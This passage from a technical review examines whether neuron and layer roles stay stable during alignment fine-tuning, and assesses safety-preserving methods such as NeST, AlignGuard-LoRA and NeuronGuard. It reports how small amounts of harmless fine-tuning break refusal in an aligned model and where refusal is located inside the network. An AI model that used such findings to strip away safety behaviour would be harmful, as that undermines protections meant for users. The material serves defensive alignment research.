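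Kleinman and colleagues tested this by blocking learning in one pathway for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature. When it began at epoch 400, the other pathway learned only the features that neither had learned yet. When it began at epoch 750, the two pathways kept their equal shares of the features.

In this model, roles stop changing because no error is left to drive change. Alignment creates new error, because the language model still answers requests that it should now refuse. The equations suggest that if alignment mainly requires more of an existing feature, the pathway that already carries most of it will grow fastest, so the old division of work survives. If alignment requires a feature that neither pathway has learned, either could learn it. The circuit studies roughly fit this pattern. The box-tracking heads kept their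 roles, while the circuits for arithmetic, which the language model did badly, seemed to change more.

Damage can also restart the competition between pathways. When the researchers blocked one pathway early in training and permanently removed one feature from the other, the blocked pathway later learned exactly that feature. Lo, Cohen and Barez saw similar recruitment after deleting place-name neurons.

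A second experiment shows that critical periods also depend on the amount of data. The task was to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. Some networks first trained on a more complex table. If that training lasted long enough, they did permanently worse on the final table when they saw only 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. With 3,000 or 4,000 entries, the earlier training did no lasting harm. When data are scarce, many solutions fit them, and the starting point influences which one the network reaches. Alignment datasets are small compared with the models they train, so by this reasoning the pretrained structure should strongly influence the result.

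### How early the early phase ends

Some researchers put the end of the early phase much sooner. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) searched for lottery tickets in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned the smallest 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from an earlier step, retrained the network and repeated the process. Resetting to step 500, little more than one epoch into training, gave subnetworks that matched the full network with 16.8% of its weights. Resetting to later than step 2,000 brought almost no further gain.

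Shuffling the weights within each layer at step 500 removed the benefit, so the position of individual weights already mattered by then. Frankle and colleagues note that the critical periods in the blur experiments last much longer than this.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort et al., 2020) studied how a network's neural tangent kernel changes over training. The kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. In very wide networks with small learning rates, it stays nearly constant, and the network learns like a linear model on fixed features. If alignment fine-tuning worked this way, each component would keep responding to nearly the same things.

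In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify when a critical period ends during a single training run. They define the period using data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, rather than blur. The period ends when these copies stop improving final accuracy. To find this point directly, they trained 200 versions of a network on CIFAR-10, each dropping the copies at a different epoch, and placed the end at epoch 24 of 200.

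Their quicker method tracks the cosine distance between the current and initial weights. They divide both the distance and the epoch number by their maximum values, fit a line to each window of five epochs, and find where the line's angle drops below 45°. This also gave epoch 24. But on that scale, 45° is the average rate of change over the whole run, so any run whose weights change direction quickly at first and slowly later must cross it, whether or not it has a critical period. Applying the rule to alignment fine-tuning would therefore identify an epoch, but wouldn't show that roles had settled by then.

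Estimates of how long the early phase lasts vary partly because each study tests for a different effect. A table in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists early phases of 10 to 20, 25 to 100 and 40 to 60 epochs on CIFAR images, and one lasting 30% to 50% of training in language models.

### Is a pretrained model past its critical period?

The argument for stable roles is that pretraining is far longer than alignment, so the components' roles should be settled long before alignment begins. In the blur experiments, changing the data after roles had settled did not change each layer's strength.

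However, alignment is more like the faults that did no lasting damage. Like swapping the class labels, it keeps the input much the same and changes what the model should do with it. Networks easily recovered from such high-level changes, so being past a critical period wouldn't prevent a model from learning to refuse. The model's layers might still keep their roles as it learns. Training on upside-down images hardly affected how Fisher information was distributed across the layers, which suggests that a network can learn a high-level change without shifting work between layers.

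The experiments also always returned to clean data. Even if a late fault has no effect after many clean epochs, roles could have changed during the fault and then changed back. Alignment doesn't end with a return to the pretraining data, so any change of role would remain.

The biggest gap is that Achille and colleagues measured layers, while most role maps list neurons, heads or directions. A layer's total Fisher information can stay constant while two of its neurons swap roles. The only single components they show are filters in the first layer. Networks trained for too long on blurred images had learned only smooth filters there, and did not develop filters for fine detail afterwards. This suggests that individual components in the first layer can keep their roles after a late change in the training data.

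### Fast behaviour, slow representations

Language models provide more direct evidence of how quickly roles change. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that left out half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but they still represented them almost identically to their permitted synonyms and could still use them as context to predict what came next. Both the similarity and the predictive ability faded only after orders of magnitude more steps.

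The time to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, as it would be for steady movement in one direction, whereas the time for the representations to fade was proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as it would be for random drift. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made the representations fade sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the fading.

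Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. If the gap also occurs in alignment fine-tuning, a component may keep responding to the same things after it stops affecting behaviour. But neither experiment taught the model a new behaviour such as refusal, and the similarity measure in the grammar experiment compared whole activation vectors, not single components.

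### CKA by epoch

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured CKA after every epoch of ordinary task fine-tuning. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their transformer layers, for up to 30 epochs on questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. This matches the late-layer pattern in other CKA studies. However, the first measurement came only after a full pass through the data, so any burst of change during that pass was already over.

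They also identified neurons in each pretrained model that responded selectively to one kind of information, such as who performed an action or when it happened, then set those neurons' weights to zero and fine-tuned the model. Without the "time" neurons, all four models scored 2.4 to 4.9 points lower on questions about time. Without the "agent" neurons, the smallest model scored 2.9 points lower on questions about who acted, but the largest scored 14.4 points higher. Fine-tuning therefore relied on the neurons identified beforehand in some cases but not in others. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

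### An early burst in alignment fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) studied alignment training itself. They used LoRA to fine-tune three base models and one instruction-tuned model, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on the preferred answers from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Training lasted 300 or 400 steps of 32 examples each, and they saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50.

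Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Here, each point is a model's activation on one prompt. The researchers link any two points closer than a certain distance, then gradually increase that distance. As it increases, clusters merge, and loops appear and fill in. A "barcode" records the distance at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. The difference between the barcodes of two neighbouring checkpoints shows how fast the shape is changing.

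In Gemma-3-1B, roles changed fastest at steps 15 to 20. In the two larger models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, they changed fastest at steps 5 to 10, after 160 to 320 examples. The pattern recurred with three random seeds in each base model. To check that change was really concentrated early, Malhotra and colleagues compared the actual order of the checkpoints with shuffled orders. The actual order had significantly more change in the first third of the window in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data.

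The burst could reflect the model adapting to the format of the conversations and may have little to do with safety, because training on helpful, harmless or mixed answers produced almost the same burst. The three base models also barely learned to refuse harmful prompts, with refusal rates staying around 2% to 3%. Only Phi-3-mini, the instruction-tuned model, began refusing more often, at rates of 8% to 40%.

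Change slowed after the peak but did not stop. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, had returned to their baseline by about step 35, while the loops were still changing faster than their baseline rate. None of these measures can confirm that roles are stable. Like CKA, persistent homology gives the same result if neurons trade places. It also doesn't record which point belongs to which prompt, so two prompts could swap positions without changing the result.

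### Fisher information before and after refusal breaks down

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured Fisher information in an already aligned model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all its weights for 25 steps on 100 harmless examples (five epochs in batches of 20). The share of harmful prompts that the model answered rose from 0% to 59.6%.

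For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues measured "sharpness", the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which shows how strongly the model's outputs respond to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. Safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's $W_{\text{down}}$, while it kept falling in the middle layers. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on science questions before the harmless examples, and its sharpness for science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. They averaged these ratios over five repeated estimates, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

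The size of the changes is harder to interpret. Achille and colleagues drew the labels from the network's own outputs, but Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals to prompts from the safety-training set. Gradients for a fixed answer shrink as the model learns to give it. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, sharpness is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$. If safety training raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99, sharpness falls a hundredfold. If harmless training then lowers $p$ to 0.967, sharpness rises about elevenfold. But $p$ is the same for every layer, so it can't explain why sharpness changed in opposite directions in the last layer and the middle layers. The location of the change is therefore better evidence than the 11.2-fold figure.

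Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. The strongest evidence is that refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and starting every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut them from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This fits the grammar experiments, where behaviour changed quickly but representations survived.

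In a patching test, copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred. That state includes everything the earlier layers wrote, and only the final rescaling and the output matrix come after it, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage was. The same 25 steps also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63% to 47%, so the damage wasn't confined to refusal.

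### Comparing the rates

These studies report time in epochs, steps or examples.

| Study | Training | Time unit | Timing | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | Images, from scratch | Epochs of about 390 steps | Critical period ends after 40 to 60 epochs | 0.05, falling |
| Luo and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on a grammar | Steps | Behaviour changes first, representations orders of magnitude later | 0.0001 |
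| Griffiths and Musolesi | Task fine-tuning | Epochs | Measured after each of up to 30 epochs | 0.00001 to 0.00004 |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Alignment with LoRA | Steps of 32 examples | Fastest change at steps 5 to 20 | 0.0002 |
| Guo and colleagues | Harmless fine-tuning of an aligned model | Examples (100, each seen five times) | Measured once, after 25 steps | 0.00005 |

Counting training in steps would not make the studies' rates of change comparable, because their learning rates differ so much. With the Adam optimiser, 25 steps at 0.00005 can move a weight by at most about 0.00125. The DPO run that Mukherjee and colleagues repeated had a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, so its weights would need about 2,500 steps to move as far. If representations fade through random drift, as in the grammar experiments, a learning rate 100 times lower would slow the fading even more, by a factor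 of 10,000. The studies also measure different things, and none tracks the role of a single component over time.

The order of events within a run is easier to compare. Change was fastest near the start in the topology study and the studies of refusal directions, and the arithmetic circuits changed less between checkpoints as training went on. An engineer who remeasures roles on a fixed schedule may therefore do so too late. NeuronGuard, a structure-aware method, refreshes its map every 200 steps. In runs like those of Malhotra and colleagues, the first refresh would come at least 180 steps after the fastest change.

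## Alignment methods that rely on a map made before training

In most structure-aware methods, developers map the components' roles once, use that map until training ends, and sometimes reuse it for later versions of the model. The results indirectly test whether roles persist, because training or protecting the mapped components should work poorly if the roles have moved elsewhere. But a method can also succeed with an outdated map if training almost any other components would have worked just as well. The experiments also start from aligned models, so none of them tests a map made from a base model.

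### How NeST makes its map

NeST strengthens refusal in an aligned model by training a small set of safety neurons and freezing the rest of the model. Behrouzi and colleagues choose the neurons in three steps.

1. They run harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones through the model. In each feed-forward block, they record the entries of $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ at every token, and keep each entry's highest value in the prompt. Averaging over tokens would dilute a signal that appears at only one or two words.
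2. For each of the two matrices in each layer, they train a linear probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe gives every entry a weight $w_i$, which is positive if a high value makes the prompt look more harmful.
3. They standardise the weights within the layer, $z_i = (w_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the layer's average weight and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. They keep the entries with a positive weight and $z_i$ above 3.

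If a layer's weights average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an entry needs a weight above 0.03 to be included in the map. Each entry comes from one matrix row, which NeST counts as a neuron, so an ordinary feed-forward neuron is counted twice. NeST selects roughly 700 of the about 262,000 rows in Llama-3.2-1B.

The harmless prompts all come from a collection of reasoning problems, so some of the selected rows may respond to the difference between a reasoning problem and an everyday request rather than to harm.

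### One update for each cluster

Next, Behrouzi and colleagues cluster the selected rows in each layer, grouping rows that are active on the same prompts. They choose the number of clusters that separates the groups most cleanly, or use a single cluster if no split is clean enough.

Each cluster gets one trainable vector $u$, which they add to every row in the cluster:

$$w'_i = w_i + u_{c(i)}$$

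Here $w_i$ is a row of the model's own weights rather than a probe weight, and $c(i)$ is the row's cluster. They train these vectors for five epochs on 20,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with refusals and half harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They then merge the vectors into the weights, so the finished model takes the same amount of compute to run as before.

On an input $x$, a row that used to produce $w_i \cdot x$ now produces $w_i \cdot x + u \cdot x$, so every row in the cluster gains the same amount. Suppose neurons 3 and 7 of the door-code assistant form a cluster and have values of 1.2 and 0.8 on a request for the code. If training finds a $u$ for which $u \cdot x$ is 0.5 on code requests and 0 on other questions, the two values rise to 1.7 and 1.3 on code requests only.

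In principle, NeST could work even with the wrong neurons. Suppose the engineer had mistakenly picked neurons 2 and 9, which are both at 0 on code requests. The same $u$ would raise both to 0.5, because $u$ itself detects code requests, whatever the neurons did before. Their output weights stay frozen, so this would help only if their combined output can push the assistant towards refusal. But NeST trains clusters throughout the network, which makes it more likely that some of them can push it that way.

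### How much the choice of neurons matters

Across ten text models, NeST cut the share of test prompts that got an unsafe answer from 44.5% to 1.1%, while training only 0.4 million weights on average. Training all the weights cut the share to 1.0%, and rank-1 LoRA, which needs no map, cut it to 7.6%.

NeST's advantage over LoRA depends on the safety classifier used. When Behrouzi and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different classifier, unsafe answers averaged 3.9% for NeST and 4.4% for LoRA. NeST still trained about a tenth as many weights as LoRA, but by this measure the map added little safety.

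Loosening the threshold from 3 to 2, which selects more rows, lowered the share of unsafe answers from 1.1% to 0.54%. Tightening it to 4 raised the share to 3.7%. Giving every row its own update lowered the share to 0.3%, and using a single cluster per layer raised it to 1.5%. Behrouzi and colleagues think the threshold results suggest that a strict threshold leaves out neurons that matter for safety. But a looser threshold also lets training change more of the network, which could reduce unsafe answers no matter which rows are added.

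Training an equal number of random rows would help separate these explanations, but Behrouzi and colleagues don't report this control. Their closest test is of SN-Tune, an earlier method that selects and trains safety neurons differently. SN-Tune trained far more weights than NeST but left the rate of unsafe answers at 50.4%, higher than with no training, so training some set of neurons is not always enough. However, the paper doesn't list SN-Tune's training data alongside that of the other methods, so the choice of neurons may not be why it failed.

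NeST also lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. Either the selected neurons also contribute to these tasks, or updating them interferes with other neurons that do.

### A repeatable map

Behrouzi and colleagues tested whether their maps were reproducible. Maps made with different random seeds had an average Jaccard overlap of 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% in Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% in Llama-3.2-1B. Maps made with harmful prompts from two different datasets overlapped by 90.2% on average.

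New prompts changed the map less than a new seed did, probably because the dataset comparison kept the seed fixed. Each probe has thousands of weights, so many weightings can separate the prompts equally well, and the seed influences which one training finds. The dataset comparison also used the same harmless prompts for both maps. Changing the seed and all the prompts together would probably give a lower overlap than either comparison did.

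Both figures compare maps of an unchanged model, so they don't measure drift. They provide a noise floor for measuring it, which few other methods have.

### Reusing the map in ten fine-tuned models

The best opportunity to test whether roles persist came when Behrouzi and colleagues reused their maps on ten models that developers had fine-tuned for particular uses, such as medicine, finance or a new language. In each one, they trained the neurons and clusters they had found in the original model, without looking for safety neurons again. The table shows the share of test prompts that got an unsafe answer in four of these models, and the average for all ten.

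| Original model | Fine-tuned for | Original | After fine-tuning | After NeST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Chinese, reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Average of all ten | | 44.5% | 53.8% | 0.8% |

Maps made before fine-tuning worked at least as well in the fine-tuned models as in the originals, where NeST reached 1.1%. If NeST depends on choosing the right neurons, the mapped neurons must still have been the right ones after fine-tuning. Otherwise, the result shows only that these neurons can learn to produce refusals.

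The results don't show which of these readings is correct. The most direct test would be to run the detection again in each fine-tuned model and compare the new map with the old one. An overlap near 76.8% would mean fine-tuning had changed the map no more than a new seed does. Behrouzi and colleagues don't report this test or one with random neurons. They also don't report results for full fine-tuning or LoRA on the ten models, so a method without a map might have done just as well.

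Random weights worked in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments, and arbitrary slices worked in SliceFine, so many different neurons would plausibly have worked here too. If information about harm survives fine-tuning for medicine or Russian, as it survived alignment in Tsatsos's tests, a shared update could enable neurons that had never carried that information to read it from the residual stream and pass it on. This could help a developer restore refusal, but it would not show whether the map was still correct.

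### Roles assigned by depth

Hierarchical Alignment relies on a general claim about what layers do at different depths and doesn't measure their roles. Zhang and Dong divide the layers into thirds and expect the bottom third to handle grammar, the middle third logic and the top third factuality and reasoning. They then run DPO with LoRA on the attention blocks of one third at a time.

For this to work as intended, each third must have its expected role and keep it throughout training. The gradient for a given goal, such as better grammar, must also fall mainly in the matching third. Zhang and Dong state this as a hypothesis, but they test it only by having another language model compare the finished models with one trained by DPO on all layers. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won minus the share it lost.

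| Layers trained | Expected role | Grammar | Logic | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | Grammar | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third | Logic | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Top third | Factuality and reasoning | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Training the top third of the layers gave the best results on logic and factuality, as expected if those layers handle reasoning. But training any third improved grammar by a similar amount, and training the layers thought to handle grammar improved it least. All three runs used the same general preference data, which did not target grammar or logic specifically.

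DPO on all layers made logic worse than in the starting model, with a net score of −0.12. Zhang and Dong didn't compare the models trained on one third with the starting model, so the gain of 0.10 may only have undone that loss. Training fewer layers may do less damage, whatever their depth. Training a third of the layers, scattered through the network, would test this.

### A subspace protected by Fisher information

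AlignGuard-LoRA protects directions in weight space while a developer fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025), the map comes from the Fisher matrix

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L\, \nabla L^\top\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change in the weights affects the loss most. The method splits each LoRA update into a part $\Delta W_A$ that lies in these directions and a remainder $\Delta W_T$ that carries the new task. It then adds a penalty of $\lambda_A \|F^{1/2} \Delta W_A\|_F^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda_A$ sets the strength of the protection.

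Suppose there are only two directions, with sensitivities of 9 and 1. Moving 0.1 in the first direction adds 9 × 0.1² = 0.09 to the penalty before it is multiplied by $\lambda_A$, and the same move in the second adds 0.01. If training reverses the two sensitivities, a penalty based on the old values still mainly protects the first direction, even though the second is now more sensitive.

AlignGuard-LoRA therefore works as intended only if the directions that matter for refusal stay the same during training. The Fisher studies in earlier sections give mixed evidence on this. The most sensitive weights stayed fairly stable in Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng's mathematics training, but Guo and colleagues saw sensitivity for refusals rise in some layers and fall in others within 25 steps.

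Another problem is that Das and colleagues define $L$ as the loss on the new task. The directions they choose, which have the largest eigenvalues, are therefore the ones that matter most for that task and may not be the ones that matter for refusal. They report that even small updates in these directions made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. But changing a sensitive direction could disrupt many behaviours at once, so this result doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety.

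In tests on Llama 3, the full method reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also uses penalties to keep the protected and unprotected parts of the update separate, so the improvement can't be credited to the Fisher map alone.

### Why frozen weights do not freeze a role

A developer could try to keep the map accurate by freezing the neurons on it, but in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, freezing did not reliably preserve safety under later fine-tuning.

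A layer's output is $f(Wh)$, where $h$ is its input, $W$ its weights and $f$ its nonlinear function. Freezing $W$ doesn't stop $h$ from changing, so the output can still change.

Suppose neuron 7 has two inputs with frozen weights of 1 and −1, and $f$ turns negative numbers into 0. Training on French changes only the earlier layers.

| Prompt | Inputs before | Output before | Inputs after | Output after |
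|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the door code | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1, so 0 |
| Ordinary question | (1, 3) | 1 − 3 = −2, so 0 | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Before training, the neuron was active on code requests and inactive on ordinary questions. Afterwards the reverse was true, although its weights had not changed.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, split the change in a layer's output into two parts:

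$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0)$$

$W_0$ and $h_0$ are the weights and inputs before fine-tuning, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in them, and $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Freezing the weights removes the second term and leaves the first. For the code request, $\Delta h$ is (−2, 1), so $W_0\,\Delta h$ is −2 − 1 = −3, which lowers the value from 2 to −1.

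Holding the activations steady on a set of test prompts removes the first term for those prompts, but the weights can still change in ways that affect other prompts.

### Constraining weights and activations together

The formula omits a third term, $\Delta W\, \Delta h$, because the product of two small changes is usually negligible. But the changes in fine-tuning may not be small, and then this term can matter more than the other two. Neuron 7 in the earlier example has weights (1, −1), inputs (3, 1) and an output of 2 on a code request.

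- If only the inputs change, to (2, 0), the output is 2 − 0 = 2.
- If only the weights change, to (0, 2), the output is 0 + 2 = 2.
- If both change, the output is 0 + 0 = 0.

Each change is harmless by itself, but together they stop the neuron from activating, so an engineer who tested the new weights on the old inputs, or the old weights on the new inputs, would find nothing wrong.

Peng and colleagues constrain both. For the weights, they run harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses and record the inputs to $W_{\text{down}}$ in the middle layers. Training can then change the weights only in directions where those inputs are close to zero, so the layer's output on them barely changes. Changing the weights from (1, −1) to (0, 2) would satisfy this rule, because the output on the recorded input (3, 1) stays at 2. The rule protects refusal only while the inputs stay near their recorded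 values.

For the activations, they train a sparse autoencoder, mostly on harmful prompts that the model refuses, and pick 100 features associated with refusal. During fine-tuning, they regularly run harmful prompts through the model and penalise any change in those features from their original values. The map is still fixed before training, but the method holds the features in place instead of relying on them to stay there.

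They fine-tuned four aligned models on ordinary tasks: classifying film reviews, classifying news stories and solving maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the three tasks. Two of the averages printed in the paper don't match its scores for the individual tasks, so the averages in the table are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights constrained | Activations constrained | Both constrained |
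|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Constraining both worked best in three of the four models, while constraining only the weights worked better in Mistral-7B. Either constraint alone prevented at least half of the unsafe answers in every model, so a fixed map of weights was useful but imperfect.

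Small gaps in the table may be noise. The paper reports two different scores for ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-2-9B on film reviews, 32.5 in its main results and 52.1 in this comparison, without stating any difference in set-up. The gap of 1.7 points between two of the Llama-2-7B columns is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Peng and colleagues also argue mathematically that both constraints are necessary, but they show only that an upper limit on the change in output depends on both terms. The actual change can be far below that limit, for instance if the two terms cancel.

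### Refreshing the map during training

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronGuard* that a map made at the start of fine-tuning quickly goes out of date. Their method makes a new one every 200 steps while a developer fine-tunes an aligned model for an ordinary task.

1. At each refresh, they train a linear classifier in every layer on 750 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The 5% of neurons with the largest weights become the new map.
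2. At every training step, they run harmful prompts through the model twice, once normally and once with the neurons on the map set to zero. They train the model to refuse both times and penalise differences between the two output distributions.
3. They also train on the developer's task. If the gradients for safety and for the task conflict, they pick one at random and remove the part of it that opposes the other.

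Setting the mapped neurons to zero forces the network to learn refusal in other neurons. At the next refresh, the classifiers can identify these neurons, and the method then sets them to zero too. Over time, refusal should spread across more of the network.

To test whether refreshing the map matters, Gao and colleagues replaced their changing map with a fixed one and kept the rest of the method. They ran six safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over ten random seeds. On the hardest test, which measures how far refusal depends on a small set of neurons, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.04 with the changing map to 0.29 with the fixed one.

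This looks like direct evidence against role persistence, but two other things could explain it. One is the training objective, which is designed to move refusal out of the mapped neurons. That would make the map outdated even if ordinary fine-tuning would have left roles unchanged.

The fixed map also came from a different detection method. Gao and colleagues took it from SafeNeuron, which compares neurons' activations on safe and unsafe prompts without training a classifier. In its original form, SafeNeuron freezes the neurons it finds during DPO, so that the rest of the network has to build backup routes to refusal. The SafeNeuron map may therefore have been worse for NeuronGuard's purposes from the first step. To isolate the effect of refreshing, Gao and colleagues would need to run their own classifiers once at the start and keep that map.

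Their experiment on refresh intervals avoids the second problem because it uses the same classifiers throughout. The last row of the table shows the fixed map for comparison.

| Steps between refreshes | Unsafe answers, other five tests | Unsafe answers, hardest test | Task accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 2,628 s |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1,427 s |
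| 200 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 829 s |
| 400 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 673 s |
| 800 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 619 s |
| Never (SafeNeuron's map) | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.92 | Not given |

Safety got steadily worse as the interval between refreshes grew from 100 to 800 steps. Refreshing more often than every 200 steps slightly improved results on the hardest test, but it took longer and lowered accuracy on the developer's task.

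The map in the last row never changed, yet on the five easier tests it did about as well as a map refreshed every 400 steps and much better than one refreshed every 800. If only age mattered, the unchanged map should have done worst on every test. The two detection methods must therefore differ in some way that affects the results, which makes it hard to attribute the rise from 0.04 to 0.29 to age.

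Even the trend across intervals has another possible explanation. Each refresh gives NeuronGuard a new set of neurons to zero out, so with short intervals the model practises refusing without many different sets. This could make refusal more robust even if no role had drifted on its own. Zeroing out more neurons at once had a similar effect, with the rate of unsafe answers on the hardest test falling from 0.10 to 0.00 as the share zeroed out rose from 1% to 20%. Choosing random neurons at the same intervals would show how much of the benefit comes from variety alone.

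The fixed map still helped a lot. With refusal training alone and no neurons set to zero, the rate of unsafe answers on the hardest test was 0.71. Adding the fixed map cut the rate to 0.29, a reduction well over half as large as the one achieved with the refreshed map.

The 200-step interval may also suit only training runs with similarly low learning rates. Gao and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate in Malhotra and colleagues' alignment runs, so 200 steps at the lower rate can move a weight only about as far as 10 steps at the higher one. A developer training at the higher rate might need to refresh the map every few steps to get the same protection.

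Gao and colleagues report how safe the models were, but not how much each map overlapped with the next. Their classifiers could measure that overlap during ordinary fine-tuning, with no neurons set to zero. This would show whether roles drift without pressure from NeuronGuard.
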